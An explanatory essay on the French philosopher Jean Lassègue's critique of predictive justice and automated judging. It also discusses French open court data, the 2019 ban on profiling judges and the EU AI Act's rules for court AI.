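# Jean Lassègue on predictive justice, legal tech and the automation of judging

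## Who is Jean Lassègue, and what is predictive justice?

Jean Lassègue (born in Paris in 1962) is a French philosopher of computing at the Centre national de la recherche scientifique (CNRS), France's public research organisation. Since 2018 he has argued, mostly in works written with the judge Antoine Garapon, that replacing a court's judgment with a calculation removes what makes it a judgment. He makes this argument in response to predictive justice, which is software that estimates the likely outcome of a case from past court decisions.

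### From Turing to the courts

Lassègue came to law from philosophy and cognitive science, the subjects of his degrees, according to the curriculum vitae that the Council of Europe (2018) issued for a study session on the future of justice. He took his doctorate at Nanterre in 1994, joined the CNRS the same year, and directed a research centre in applied epistemology at the École polytechnique in 2010 and 2011. His thesis was about the British mathematician Alan Turing, and he has since published two books on him.

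Turing explained computation in 1936 by imagining a machine that follows fixed rules to read a symbol on a tape, write another in its place and move along by one square. On this account, computing means rewriting marks without relying on what they mean. This leads fairly directly to the view that runs through Lassègue's work, that computing is a stage in the history of writing. The law professor Stéphane de La Rosa describes the work in those terms in his preface to Benisty (2021), *Varia autour de Justice digitale*, a collection of responses by three lawyers and a computer scientist.

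The other main influence is Ernst Cassirer, the German philosopher who held that people understand the world through systems of signs such as language, myth and science. Cassirer, on whom Lassègue published a book in 2016, thought of law in a similar way. Benisty, who teaches private law at Créteil, credits Cassirer with the idea that law can change its rules, even reverse their original meaning, and still bind people. If law depends on signs whose meaning can change, then a new way of writing signs is a legal matter as well as a technical one.

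Garapon supplied the knowledge of courts. He had written his thesis on judicial ritual and was secretary general of the Institut des hautes études sur la justice (IHEJ), a French institute for the study of justice, where Lassègue was an associate researcher by 2018. Lassègue's curriculum vitae lists philosophy of law among his fields, but none of the earlier publications selected in it is about courts. His partnership with Garapon probably led him to the subject.

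The central claim of Garapon and Lassègue's first book together, *Justice digitale* (2018), is that computing is a new kind of writing whose own rules compete with law. They call computer code and data digital writing, and its arrival a graphic revolution, meaning that it changes law as earlier changes in writing did. Garapon and Lassègue (2021) restated the thesis in *Le numérique contre le politique*, describing computing as a new "legality", which they also call digital legality. By this they mean an autonomous system of constraints for producing actions that are correct by computing's own standards. They had already studied in the courts how it interferes with legal rules and judicial institutions. They call the change "symbolic" because it alters how people use a society's shared signs, and with them the whole body of norms. The book concludes that no "technical mechanism" without a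 moral point of view should replace the judge.

A claim of this kind is hard to test, because a very accurate program would not refute it and a bad one would do little to confirm it. Benisty notes that the book looks for the new tools' "anthropological resonance" rather than weighing their usefulness. The publisher promises that the book will calm readers' fears about the digital revolution, but Benisty reads it as a warning, which seems closer to the truth.

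### How a forecast comes about

Suppose a warehouse worker with eight years' service and a salary of €2,500 a month contests her dismissal for repeated lateness. All the numbers here are invented. Her lawyer enters the ground of dismissal, her length of service, her salary and the court. The software searches 12,000 judgments on dismissal and finds 200 with the same ground and between six and ten years' service. The employee won 124 of these cases, so the software shows a 62 per cent probability of winning. It then drops the lowest and highest quarters of the 124 awards and gives the range of the rest as the likely award: €10,000 to €16,000, with a middle value of €12,500. Multiplying that middle value by 0.62 gives €7,750, a rough estimate of the claim's value before legal costs, which the lawyer can compare with any settlement the employer offers.

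The estimate depends on which cases count as alike. If the lawyer restricts the search to the worker's own court, perhaps only 20 judgments remain, with 14 wins, and the probability rises to 70 per cent. But the usual 95 per cent margin of error is about 7 points either way for the 200 cases and about 20 points for the 20, so the local figure is compatible with anything from about 50 to 90 per cent. A wider search gives a more precise estimate, but from cases that resemble hers less. More elaborate software can weight the points of resemblance instead of filtering on them, though a person or a program still has to determine which points matter. *Arbitrer*, a French book chapter on AI in legal expertise, rightly puts the word "similar" in quotation marks in its definition of predictive justice.

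The 62 per cent is a frequency among other people's cases, and no step establishes whether the worker was late as often as her employer alleges, or whether lateness justified dismissing her.

The software must also extract the facts from the judgments before it can compare them. The law professor Bruno Dondero told CNRS Le journal, for its 2017 article *La justice à l'heure des algorithmes et du big data*, that France posed a particular difficulty. Many French judges write in a literary style and follow no fixed template, and Dondero doubted that programs could interpret irony, metaphor or allusion. This objection is now much weaker, because large language models handle such prose far better than the software of 2017 did.

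Scholars have never been quite comfortable with the term "predictive justice". Léonard and Moritz (2022), in *Outils de « justice prédictive »*, a study of the professions concerned, keep it in quotation marks and treat the concept as fairly recent. Basile Darmois, in Benisty's collection, prefers "computer-assisted justice". De La Rosa writes of software that can purportedly foresee a court's decision. The term has stuck, and in the sense used here it means forecasting what courts will do. This excludes the algorithm in an American study, reported by CNRS Le journal, that compared judges with an algorithm in decisions on whether to jail defendants before trial, because that algorithm forecast how defendants would behave.

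### Who uses the forecast, and for what

The forecast is a bargaining tool for lawyers. It helps them decide whether to sue, what to ask for and when to settle. Insurers can use the same figures to decide whether to fund a claim or how much money to set aside against one. The judge does not have to see the figures, and they affect courts indirectly, since parties who settle because of a forecast do not come before a judge.

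When the same range of awards appears on a judge's screen, its role changes, because a summary of past decisions now helps to shape new ones. The judge remains free to depart from it, at least formally. Critics point to automation bias, the human tendency to favour a system's suggestion and disregard contrary information even when that information is correct. According to Benisty, this is why the scholars most hostile to the machine reject every form of cooperation with it, since they think the human would eventually lose control. Sontag Koenig (2024), in *Impact du numérique sur la justice*, a survey of digital tools in French justice, sees a further difficulty in the fact that private companies design and sell the software. Ethical questions become especially pressing when people in the public service of justice start to use it.

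A machine could also decide the case, so that the €12,500 became the award. Benisty raises the possibility of an AI ruling at first instance and a human judge hearing the appeal. Garapon and Lassègue resist the prospect of machines deciding cases most firmly, and it is very different from selling a forecast to an insurer.

However, some of the move towards automated judging happened without AI. The sociologist Benoit Bastard told CNRS Le journal that a driver in France can pay a fixed fine instead of appearing in court, and that prosecutors propose penalties in proportion to the alcohol in a driver's blood. These measures reduce the courts' workload and leave little room for considering the individual case. Bastard thought the tendency was older than computing, which is a difficulty for any theory that digital writing caused it. Lassègue and Garapon can reply that software extends the tendency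 to disputes that no printed scale could cover. In that case, though, digital writing would have sped up a change that had already begun.

### What legal tech firms were selling

Legal tech means companies and software that automate legal work. Around 2017 and 2018, legal tech start-ups offered to draft legal documents, analyse cases by searching the relevant texts, and estimate the chances of winning a lawsuit. Some of the forecasting systems also calculated likely damages and took account of earlier decisions by the judge who was to hear the case. This practice is related to the profiling of judges, which France banned in 2019.

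The sellers presented these products as help. Thomas Saint-Aubin, head of research and development at the firm Seraphin Legal, told CNRS Le journal that nobody meant to "replace" lawyers. He said software would take over the laborious tasks and leave them the analysis, the argument and the human contact. He also expected it to reduce the courts' workload and probably make the law more uniform, since people would rely more on earlier decisions. The products are built on legal data, which was to be opened under a 2016 law, and Saint-Aubin had campaigned for years for free access to it.

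In *L'éthique de la justice prédictive*, Louis Larret-Chahine (2018), co-founder of the forecasting firm Predictice, separated the ideal of justice from the legal and political quarrels of the French court system, and maintained that legal professionals do not confuse the two. The separation suits a company whose product deals with the everyday business of the courts. *Justice digitale* makes it hard to sustain, because Garapon and Lassègue hold that the ordinary ways of holding a trial are part of what makes its outcome just.

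His article appeared in *Les métiers du droit au défi du numérique*, an issue of the journal *Enjeux numériques* introduced by Trassoudaine and Dardayrol (2018). In the same issue, Bruno Deffains wrote about the economic impact of legal tech, and Garapon and Harold Épineuse wrote about justice in the digital age. A market for legal tech evidently existed by then, but much of what companies announced was still exploratory, or close to fantasy in the opinion of *CNRS Le journal*, and the book's robot judge did not yet exist.

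### Lassègue's statements since 2018

Press interviews with Lassègue are hard to find. Garapon, the judge, has presented many programmes on the radio station France Culture and is a much more public figure, so it is easy to credit Lassègue, the philosopher, with Garapon's remarks. Below is a record of who wrote or said what.

- May 2018, with Garapon: the two men presented their book at a law faculty in Paris, as announced in Université Paris-Panthéon-Assas' *Justice digitale* (2018).
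- June 2018, alone: Lassègue gave a half-hour talk, "What is AI?", at the Council of Europe session.
- 2018 to 2021, with Garapon: they ran "droit et mathématiques", a seminar of about twenty sessions on the relations between law and mathematics. The foreword to Sontag Koenig's survey lists it, together with their two French books, among the earlier work on which France's present institute for research on law and justice builds.
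- 2019, alone: Lassègue (2019), in *L'Intelligence artificielle, technologie de la vision numérique du monde*, an article for the legal journal Les Cahiers de la Justice, examined AI through its aims, its relation to calculation, its methods and the knowledge it produces. His hypothesis is that AI serves to confirm a picture of the world, made of letters and numbers, that computing had already spread.
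- 2020, alone: he gave a presentation under the title of the 2018 book for a Montréal research project on cyberjustice, which AJCACT's *Jean Lassègue* records, and a public talk with the same short title in Nancy on 14 October, for which the notice is RISC's *Justice digitale* (2020).
- 2020, with the mathematician Giuseppe Longo: Longo and Lassègue (2020), in *Actualité de Turing*, returned to Turing's way of writing and to his legacy.
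- 2021, with Garapon: "Justice digitale deux ans après", a look back at their own book, closes Benisty's collection. The collection came out of a study day at Créteil in November 2018, which both authors attended.
- September 2021, with Garapon: *Le numérique contre le politique* moved the argument from writing to space. Legal institutions rest on a shared physical and symbolic space, Garapon and Lassègue argue, and the rules of computing both do without that space and weaken it. They call the loss despatialisation. Courts have a smaller part in this book, which also deals with online platforms, social networks, remote hearings and information warfare.
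- 2025, with Longo: *L'empire numérique* pursued the effects of computing on knowledge, from scientific inquiry to legal theory.
- December 2025, alone: Lassègue contributed "Délégation aux machines et dépossession de soi" (delegation to machines and dispossession of oneself) to a collection edited by Alombert, Leveau-Vallier and Loreaux (2025), *Penser l'intelligence artificielle*. The launch followed in January 2026. The chapter stands in the part of the volume on the politics of AI.
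- October 2026, with Garapon: the date announced for *Digital Justice*, their first book together in English.

Cambridge University Press (2026) gave publication dates of 7 and 31 October for different formats of this last book, but its publication remains unconfirmed. The publisher's description combines the graphic revolution from the 2018 book with the loss of space from the 2021 book. It also raises the question, reflected in the subtitle, *Technology, Impartiality and the Law*, of whether turning law into digital form is a suitable way to make it impartial. The book argues that the graphic revolution transforms the conditions of impartiality. This addresses the strongest case for automated justice, since freedom from human bias is a large part of what its sellers promise.

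The English book is also to consider how automated systems might fit into the social space in which law operates. This departs only partly from the 2021 book. In one of its headings, the authors already credited digital technology with "immense resources" for rebuilding shared space, so even then they were not asking courts to do without computers.

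## What does Lassègue think is lost when judging becomes calculation?

Lassègue accepts computers in the courts but objects to letting a calculation replace the judge's decision. He has developed this objection over several books, mostly with Garapon and lately with Longo. His argument begins with a fact about how computers handle signs and ends with a claim about what happens to people who hand over their judgment. The steps vary greatly in strength, and some of the later ones are more convincing than the theory of writing on which they are based.

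### Signs without meaning

Computing, as Turing described it, rewrites marks without relying on what they mean. If someone had replaced the word "lateness" with the same nonsense syllable in every judgment and in the query from the warehouse worker's lawyer, the program would have found the same 200 judgments and shown the same 62 per cent.

In *L'alphabet de l'esprit*, an early draft of the introduction to their 2025 book, Lassègue and Longo place this fact in a very long history. They adopt the historian Clarisse Herrenschmidt's hypothesis that the digital is the latest stage in fifty-three centuries of writing. They give the alphabet a major part in that history, since it already breaks speech into a small set of letters that mean nothing individually. Computing adds rules of calculation for rewriting the letters and a machine to apply the rules. Lassègue and Longo therefore base their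 account on the concepts of writing, calculation and the machine. Unlike a clerk's register, which needs a reader, a program rewrites text without one, so one can see why Lassègue and Garapon call the change a graphic revolution.

This history is also an argument against the view that judging is computation, which Benisty says most computer scientists hold. On this view, evidence and laws are the input, a decision is the output, and a machine that computes without error is simply a better judge. Lassègue and Longo reply that people project the computer onto the mind and then compare the two, usually to humans' disadvantage. They argue that signs are collective and public, and that the digital grew out of changes to those signs, so it was never inside anyone's head. Lassègue also hypothesized in 2019 that AI confirms a picture of the world that computing had already spread. This suggests that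 even a program that matched judges' decisions perfectly would not prove that judging is calculation, because someone had to turn the judgments into letters and numbers before the two could be compared.

The argument so far does not show that anything is lost. A printing press also reproduces statutes without regard to their meaning, which does the law no harm because people read what is printed. People can read a program's output too, so the formal character of computing matters only where nobody reads the output before it takes effect. Even a language model that summarises a judgment well is calculating over encoded text. Lassègue's premise is therefore true of every program, however good, and so cannot be used to predict what a particular one will get wrong.

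Benisty has reservations about the hypothesis of a graphic revolution. He describes the authors' position as being that digital writing performs exceptionally well but impoverishes the meaning of whatever it handles, and strips social life of a symbolic dimension that it cannot render. The word "impoverishes" raises an obvious technical difficulty. A table that reduces a judgment to a ground of dismissal, a length of service and an award does discard most of it, but that was its designer's choice, and a program that works on the full text can keep much more.

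"Justice digitale deux ans après", Garapon and Lassègue's look back at the book, has two parts, called "Point d'arrivée" and "Nouveau départ". The new departure was probably the turn to space, which they completed in their 2021 book. There they keep the idea of a graphic revolution but trace it to a crisis in late nineteenth-century mathematics. Mathematicians had by then found several consistent geometries, could no longer trust their intuition of a single space, and turned to deduction by rules for handling symbols. Computing came out of that work. Garapon and Lassègue also complain that lawyers overvalue the text and often confuse it with the law itself. This is a significant adjustment, because if the text is only one part of law, a new way of writing texts can hardly transform law on its own, and their argument has to depend largely on space.

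### A rival legality

Garapon and Lassègue write that digital legality produces "correct" action, by which they mean action that is efficient, responsive and *juste*. The French word means both "accurate" and "just", and much of the dispute is about whether accuracy can substitute for justice.

Code constrains people differently from a statute. If a statute sets a deadline of thirty days, a latecomer can still file and ask a judge for more time, but if an online form closes on the thirtieth day, there is nobody to ask. On the big commercial platforms, the authors add, algorithms determine both the framework for people's dealings with one another and the dealings themselves, under rules that users cannot access and that keep changing.

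Lassègue and Garapon took the phrase "code is law" from the American jurist Lawrence Lessig. Fronza and Caruso asked Garapon about it in an interview without Lassègue, *Ti faresti giudicare da un algoritmo?* (2018). Garapon answered that engineers claim to find correlations that neither judges nor legislators can see, and that they bring a private, commercial logic into a public decision this way.

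Code does seem able to compete with law, but it is less clear that code is autonomous. A company wrote the online form, and parliament can order the company to add a button for late claims. On this view, the rivalry is between public institutions and firms, and the kind of writing involved is secondary. Garapon and Lassègue would not accept this, since they conclude that the conflict is an antinomy, a contradiction that no adjustment removes. But then their hope of using digital technology to rebuild shared space is hard to explain.

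### What a trial does with a room

Garapon and Lassègue trace the antinomy to space. They distinguish geometrical space, a neutral medium for measurement, from spatiality, the experience of building a space together in order to live in it. Since Descartes, people have been able to describe geometrical space with numbers, using coordinates. Spatiality depends on meaning, and here they follow Cassirer, for whom space gets its structure from the way people organise meaning. They also cite the sociologist Georg Simmel on the door, which closes off a piece of the world and lets people step back out of it. They think law rests on this lived space, and they call the loss of it despatialisation.

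*Justice digitale* compares the trial to classical theatre, with its unities of time, place and action. In the passage Benisty quotes, lawyers, judge, experts, witnesses and public meet in one room to decide and end a dispute, and this concentration makes each side use every argument and resource it has. Benisty finds the book forceful on how this calms a conflict. If the warehouse worker settles for €7,750 because of a forecast, she may benefit, but nobody has heard her give her account of the mornings in question in front of the employer who disputes it.

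A remote hearing still deals with one dispute at an appointed hour, but it does not bring the participants together in one room. Garapon and Lassègue think that this also takes away the overall view, the public assembly, the bodily presence of the participants and the ritual surroundings, and reduces communication to information. They also connect equality of arms, the principle that each side must have the same chance to present its case, with a gaze that everyone present shares. On a video link, each participant sees what a camera frames and cannot easily tell where anyone else is looking.

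A remote hearing still has a human judge, and a clerk could read out a program's decision in a packed courtroom with all three unities intact. Losing the courtroom is therefore separate from losing the judge, and a critic of automated judging cannot use an argument about courtrooms to settle who, or what, may decide. France's highest courts also work mostly from written submissions, and their judgments are still binding. The authors could answer that the parties have usually already had a hearing in a lower court.

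Litigants may not miss the ritual as much as jurists do. The legal scholar Bordere (2024), in *Le pantin algorithmique*, observed that French jurists writing about digital justice often invoke the litigant as a rhetorical tool or pretext, although most of the technology they discuss affects litigants only indirectly. Lassègue and Longo write that where corruption is endemic or social conflict acute, people who welcome digital tools for dispensing justice are probably making a demand for emancipation that deserves a hearing.

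### When a rule should give way

The argument from exceptions needs no theory of writing or of space, and it is the better for that. Garapon and Lassègue held in *Justice digitale* that a rule's value depends on the power to suspend it, either for higher reasons of general interest or out of respect for fundamental rights. A law that determines everything, in the words that Benisty quotes, "becomes inhuman and antipolitical". Spelled out, the reasoning needs something like these premises:

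1. No legislator foresees every case.
2. Some cases therefore fall under the wording of a rule although applying it would violate a right or defeat an important public interest.
3. In those cases somebody must have the power to suspend the rule.
4. A calculation applies its rule to every case that meets the conditions.
5. So a court that only calculates will sometimes do wrong by following the law exactly.

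Suppose the warehouse worker was late because her child had hospital treatment every morning for two months, and none of the 200 judgments involved anything similar. The program groups her with the other latecomers, but her lawyer can ask a judge to treat her case as different.

Premise 4 is more vulnerable than it looks. A programmer can write in exceptions, though this only produces a longer rule that will also fail to cover some cases. A current language model, however, can read the worker's file, pick out the hospital appointments and suggest that the usual approach should not apply. But it has no authority to set the law aside and is in no position to answer for doing so. The argument therefore still holds as one about responsibility, and it would hold even if the machine reasoned flawlessly.

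Benisty disputes premise 3. He agrees that humans should judge, and he sees the seed of totalitarianism in a law that developed mechanically, with no variation in interpretation. But he thinks the authors exalt the judge's freedom far too much. In the continental tradition, a judge essentially applies the general rule. If judges may depart from it in the name of ever more numerous and vague rights, or of an elastic general interest, political power risks becoming subject to the whims of a few.

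Lassègue seems right that judges may set aside a rule that conflicts with higher law, but not that they may do so for the sake of the general interest. When a French court refuses to apply a statute that conflicts with the European Convention on Human Rights, it uses a power that the legal order gives it, and a higher court can review its reasons. A judge who appeals to the general interest often has no such text to point to, and then the parliament that passed the rule has the better claim to say what the general interest is.

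### From what judges do to what they should do

Statistics can affect a decision that the judge still formally makes. In their chapter on prediction, Garapon and Lassègue argue that the approach only appears to be free of norms, and that it overrides the distinction between describing and prescribing. What a judge should do doesn't follow logically from a percentage, so their claim must be about how judges behave when they see one.

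Garapon, speaking for himself, described to Fronza and Caruso how predictions could influence a judge. A French start-up was offering to tell judges how a hundred of their colleagues would decide the case at hand. A judge who learns that 70 per cent would decide one way may follow them and feel less responsible for the result, a herd effect (*effet moutonnier*). Garapon added that the same figures might instead bring out a judge's courage to decide against the majority.

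To illustrate the herd effect with invented numbers, suppose 70 of 100 judges favour one outcome, and a third of the dissenters join the majority each time the vendor publishes new figures. The majority grows to 80 and then to about 87, though no one has made a new legal argument. To a newcomer, the figures would look like growing agreement among judges who decided independently. This step in the argument is only as strong as the evidence that judges conform in this way.

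Garapon also argued in the interview that law has a causality of its own, in which a judge applies a rule in the light of a higher rule or principle. Once observed regularities replace this causality, he said, the distinction between law and fact disappears. French jurists call this the "factualisation" of law, and Bordere examined who believes in it in *Les algorithmes rêvent-ils d'un droit factualisé ?*. Her corpus, closed in June 2022, contains 431 publications on case-law databases and predictive justice. The argument occurs in 42 per cent of the academic texts (102) and 15 per cent of those by practitioners (25). Nearly half of those 25 practitioners drew on earlier statements of the idea, including an article that Garapon published in 2017.

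Bordere concludes that the scholars are defending themselves. For about a century, French legal scholarship has depended on drawing general rules from the decisions of the highest courts, and software that looks for patterns in millions of lower-court judgments doesn't need those rules. This would explain why professors like the argument so much more than practitioners do, though it wouldn't make the argument false.

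Bordere's more serious objection is that nobody can assess how far software makes a judge's reasoning factual without knowing how that judge already reasons. The syllogism of rule, facts and conclusion describes, at best, reasoning in the highest courts. The tribunal that hears the warehouse worker's case will probably spend most of its time on how often the worker was late. Lassègue is peripheral to Bordere's study. She cites the chapter he and Garapon published in 2020 on the "myth" of delegation to machines as one example of the claim that the tools alter lawyers' reasoning.

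Garapon and Lassègue are more convincing when they point out, in the same chapter on prediction, that a calculation is hard to contest in court. An appeal attacks the judge's reasoning, for example by arguing that the judge misread the statute or ignored a document. The warehouse worker's figure of 62 per cent contains no reasoning to attack. Her lawyer can dispute the choice of the 200 cases, but nothing about her own conduct can refute the figure, because it is consistent with her being in the other 38 per cent.

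A court could order the vendor to disclose its data and method, which would expose some errors. A higher court can quash a judgment because a stated reason is bad, even if the judge found that reason after deciding, as sceptics say judges sometimes do. A program could also print reasons alongside its result, but unless the result depends on them in the same way, an appeal against those reasons would leave the result unchanged.

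### Delegation and dispossession

The title of Lassègue's chapter for Alombert and colleagues, on delegation to machines and dispossession of oneself, extends the concern from the people a court judges to those who hand over the judging. The earlier works suggest what the reasoning might be. Lassègue and Longo hold that communities must keep reworking their signs to go on making meaning with them. Legal rules are such signs, and applying them is part of reworking them. Garapon similarly told Fronza and Caruso that applying a rule renews it and sometimes changes it imperceptibly. On this reasoning, a society that left the application of its rules to machines would lose the practice of making those rules its own, even though the rules remained.

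But almost everyone already delegates judging to judges, and few people feel dispossessed by it. Lassègue needs to explain why delegating it to a machine is different. The most likely reason is that judges belong to the community whose rules they rework, and must answer to it. That is plausible, but like the argument from exceptions, it ends up depending on responsibility, and it draws little on the history of the alphabet.

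Lassègue also cannot hold that delegating to machines always dispossesses people, since he and Longo recall that mechanisation helped to make slavery illegitimate. Garapon compares software with the watch and the train, which people learned to live with, and told Fronza and Caruso that he wants to "civilise" it in the same way. In *The challenges to justice during the third stage of the digital era*, Épineuse and Garapon urge the justice ministry to reorganise so that its work and the machines' complement each other. The remaining question is which tasks in a court keep the rules alive. Searching 12,000 judgments is hardly one of them, but deciding whether a child's hospital treatment excuses lateness very probably is.

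## How does his critique bear on open court data and the 2019 ban on profiling judges?

Software can search 12,000 judgments only if somebody has released them. The French parliament ordered the release of court judgments in 2016, and in 2019 it criminalized using them to profile judges by name. Lassègue mainly objects to the calculation itself. Because that rarely requires judges' names, the ban does little to meet his objection, though critics of predictive justice might welcome it.

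### Two laws and a timetable

The law of 7 October 2016 "for a digital republic" established open data for court decisions. Article 20 covers the administrative courts, which hear disputes with public authorities, and article 21 covers the ordinary civil and criminal courts. French courts had previously published a selection of their decisions, and the law aimed to make nearly all of them available free of charge. Parliament added the articles by amendment and without an impact study, according to the Ministère de la Justice's *Rapport sur l’évolution de l’open data des décisions de justice* (2025), written by a working group under the retired judge Daniel Ludet.

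Article 33 of the law of 23 March 2019 requires courts to hide the names of parties and third parties from the public. The names of judges and clerks stay visible unless publication would threaten their safety or privacy, or that of people close to them. The Senate had wanted to prevent any identification of judges, as the Union syndicale des magistrats (2025), the largest union of French judges, recalled in a note to Ludet's group. The government and the National Assembly preferred to keep the names and restrict what people could do with them.

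The ban forbids anyone to reuse the identity data of judges or clerks with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting their real or supposed professional practices. Offenders risk five years in prison and a fine of €300,000, the same penalties as for collecting personal data unfairly. In *Amendement n° 1425*, which introduced the ban, Terlier, Forteza and colleagues (2018) gave two examples of findings they wanted to prevent: that a certain judge is more repressive than another, and that a judge sides with women more often than with men.

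Deputies referred the law to the Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court, before it took effect. The court's *Décision n° 2019-778 DC* (2019) upheld the ban. The Conseil accepted that profiling could expose judges to pressure and encourage litigants to shop for a favourable court, and it found no breach of the right to a fair trial. Its reasoning concerns profiling's effects on the courts and doesn't depend on whether judging can be a calculation.

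A decree of 29 June 2020 set out how publication would work. The Ministère de la Justice's *Arrêté du 28 avril 2021* (2021) then fixed a timetable, which the ministry has since amended several times. By July 2025 the free database of the Court of Cassation, France's highest ordinary court, held nearly 1.3 million decisions. About 500,000 were civil rulings by courts of appeal, but only some 10,000 came from the commercial courts, which had joined at the end of 2024. Employment tribunal judgments, which would most resemble the warehouse worker's case, were due to be added later. The ministry planned to add final criminal judgments by the end of 2026.

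Since 2025 the dispute has been about whether to publish the names at all. Ludet's group recommended, almost unanimously, that courts hide the names of judges, clerks and lawyers before publication, and its draft text kept the 2019 ban on profiling judges. Article 10 of a 2026 criminal justice bill took up the idea, but the Senate removed lawyers from it, according to an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale. The Assembly then deleted the article by adopting amendments from several deputies, including Houlié's *Amendement n° 6* (2026). The final outcome remains unconfirmed, but the 2019 rules still apply unless the final law restored article 10.

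### The same refusals counted in two ways

Suppose four judges at one court each decide 200 asylum appeals, sitting alone, and refuse 90, 75, 65 and 60 per cent of them. A table listing these rates by name would fall under the ban, because it reuses the judges' identity data and lets readers compare them. Replacing the names with letters would probably not make the table lawful, since whoever made it had to use the names to sort the decisions.

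The court as a whole refused 580 of 800 appeals, or 72.5 per cent. The ban does not cover this figure, because calculating it requires only the name of the court. But a second court where all four judges refused 145 appeals each would have the same rate, even though it would make little difference there who heard an appeal, and might make a great deal of difference at the first court.

The named table would not prove unequal treatment either. With 200 cases each, a gap of 30 points is far too large to be due to chance, but the strictest judge may have heard the weakest appeals. A researcher would need to know how the court allocated its cases. Decisions made by panels are even harder to interpret. The Union syndicale des magistrats objects that statistics can label the presiding judge of a criminal court as lax or severe even though the other members of the panel change at almost every hearing.

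### Supra Legem's part in the ban

Something close to the named table had already alarmed judges' unions. In 2016 two developers built Supra Legem, a site that searched court decisions and used machine learning to tag them by topic and by winner. In *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*, one of the developers, writing as pommedeterresautee, says it was a side tool for tax work and they were not trying to score judges. A union of administrative judges nevertheless told an official inquiry into open data, led by the law professor Loïc Cadiet, that the site had classed judges by their decisions in immigration cases. Two other judges' unions cited the same experience, and one of them warned that such statistics stigmatised individual judges and eroded trust.

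Supra Legem's link with the ban is real but indirect. Cadiet's report named profiling as a central danger and mentioned Supra Legem in a footnote. It reached the ministry in January 2018, ten months before the amendment by Terlier and colleagues. They did not mention the site, however, and neither of their examples concerns immigration. Twelve days before that amendment, Forteza and Belhamiti (2018), in *Amendement n° CL721*, had proposed a broader ban on any reuse of judges' names, but their amendment lapsed. Supra Legem probably gave the unions their best example without determining the form of the ban.

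### Pressure on judges and the public's right to know

The Union syndicale des magistrats gives examples of judges whom strangers confronted in their private lives. A parent at her son's school all but ordered one judge to justify an acquittal, and others work under their maiden names to protect their children. These incidents are serious, but open data has little to do with most of them. The parent, for instance, had seen the judge's name in the press. Ludet's group found only one established case resulting directly from open data, in which holidaymakers demanded that a judge account for her or his decisions. Threats usually come during the trial, before the judgment is published, and the group acknowledged that the safety argument was mainly precautionary.

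Profiling can put pressure on a judge without any threat. A judge who expects to appear as the most lenient in a published table may pass a harsher sentence to avoid that ranking, and nobody would know. This pressure seems a better reason for the ban than judges' physical safety. The Ministère de la Justice reports that legal publishers and legal tech firms have obeyed the ban, but that anyone on the internet, including foreign operators, can easily profile judges and nobody really checks.

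The arguments on the other side mostly concern hiding judges' names, which is a different measure from banning the analysis of those names. The Syndicat de la magistrature, another judges' union, told Ludet's group that naming judges is part of the accountability that the 1789 Declaration of Rights requires of public officials. Lawyers added that they need to know who a judge is in order to challenge a biased one. The group replied that the parties learn the judge's name during the proceedings, before the decision is released as open data. That answers the lawyers' point for a single case, but a pattern of bias only becomes visible across many cases.

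In *Amendement n° 26*, another amendment deleting article 10, K/Bidi, Castor and colleagues (2026) argued that private actors with ample resources could rebuild the missing information, while citizens and independent researchers would lose access to it. The same argument counts against the ban. An insurer with hundreds of cases before one court can learn from its own files which judges are generous. The warehouse worker has one case and no such files, and a public table would narrow the gap.

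On balance, the fear of pressure on judges justifies a ban on published rankings much better than a ban on research. The 2019 wording makes no exception for research, but Parliament could let approved researchers group decisions by judge, with codes in place of names, and publish only the range of results. The public would then learn that judges' refusal rates at the first court run from 60 to 90 per cent, but not which judge has which rate.

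The bar was less worried about the software than the judges were. *Legaltechs du domaine de la jurimétrie* (2020), by the Conseil national des barreaux, is based on a study that this national lawyers' body commissioned from the consultancy Sopra Steria Next. The consultants put Predictice, Larret-Chahine's firm, at the top of a list of twelve products, held eight interviews with companies and designed tests on five ordinary cases, including an unfair dismissal and a divorce. The lawyers' conclusions dealt much more with the tools' benefits than with their risks. They dismissed "predictive justice" as a marketing concept and recommended the word "jurimetrics" instead.

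They also found, less reassuringly, that none of the companies trained users to understand the statistics, and that some left known biases uncorrected on the theory that a large number of decisions would average them out. Averaging works only for random errors. If courts have awarded one group of claimants too little for years, adding more of their judgments will make the estimate of that unfair amount more precise, and the software will then present it as the likely award.

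### Lassègue's position

Lassègue has made no known public statement on the ban. *Justice digitale* came out months before deputies proposed the ban, so we can only infer his position from his general arguments.

His main objection still applies under the ban. Deleting every judge's name from the 200 judgments behind the warehouse worker's forecast would not change the figure of 62 per cent. The developer pommedeterresautee reached the same conclusion and told Cadiet's inquiry that judges' names did not improve the model.

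Case Law Analytics, a product that the Conseil national des barreaux examined, takes a fairly small set of decisions, describes each by up to several hundred criteria, and shows how "100 virtual judges" would decide the user's case. Garapon very probably had this product in mind when he described the herd effect. The product does not compare real judges, so the ban does not seem to apply to it. An anonymous majority may even be harder to resist than a ranking of named judges, because it looks like the opinion of the whole profession.

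Lassègue's other ideas support opposite answers on whether to publish judges' names. Despatialisation is a reason to hide them, since a database separates a judge's name from the hearing and lets people who were never there search for it. But his argument from exceptions depends on judges answering for their decisions, which gives the public good reason to know who they are. That argument is the sounder part of his case, so he should probably favour publishing the names.

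He would have more reason to support Cadiet's proposal than the ban. According to a ministerial answer published by the Assemblée nationale, Cadiet recommended regulating predictive tools themselves, through transparency, light public oversight and certification. Unlike the ban, such rules would give the worker's lawyer something to contest when the other side relies on a percentage. The ban does show that ordinary law can restrain software firms, which counts against the supposed antinomy between law and digital legality.

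### Courts under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the tools more directly by classing some AI for courts as high-risk. The class covers systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a concrete set of facts, as well as similar uses in alternative dispute resolution. Classification depends on the use the maker intends, so a program that estimates an award of €10,000 to €16,000 can be high-risk if designed for judges but fall outside this class if designed for insurers. Purely administrative tools, such as the software the Court of Cassation uses to hide names, also fall outside it.

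Providers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, check the quality of their data, document how the system works and design it so that a person can oversee it. The Act explicitly mentions automation bias in connection with this oversight. People significantly affected by a decision can demand a clear explanation of the system's role in it. This partly answers Garapon and Lassègue's complaint that a calculation is hard to contest, but such an explanation is still not a legal reason that a higher court can quash.

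The Act's preamble states that AI may support judges' decisions but should not replace them, and that the final decision must remain a human one. This is very close to Lassègue's conclusion, but a preamble only guides interpretation and creates no duty by itself. The binding duties for high-risk systems in courts were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital law, postponed them to 2 December 2027.

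## Do the tools used in courts bear out his critique?

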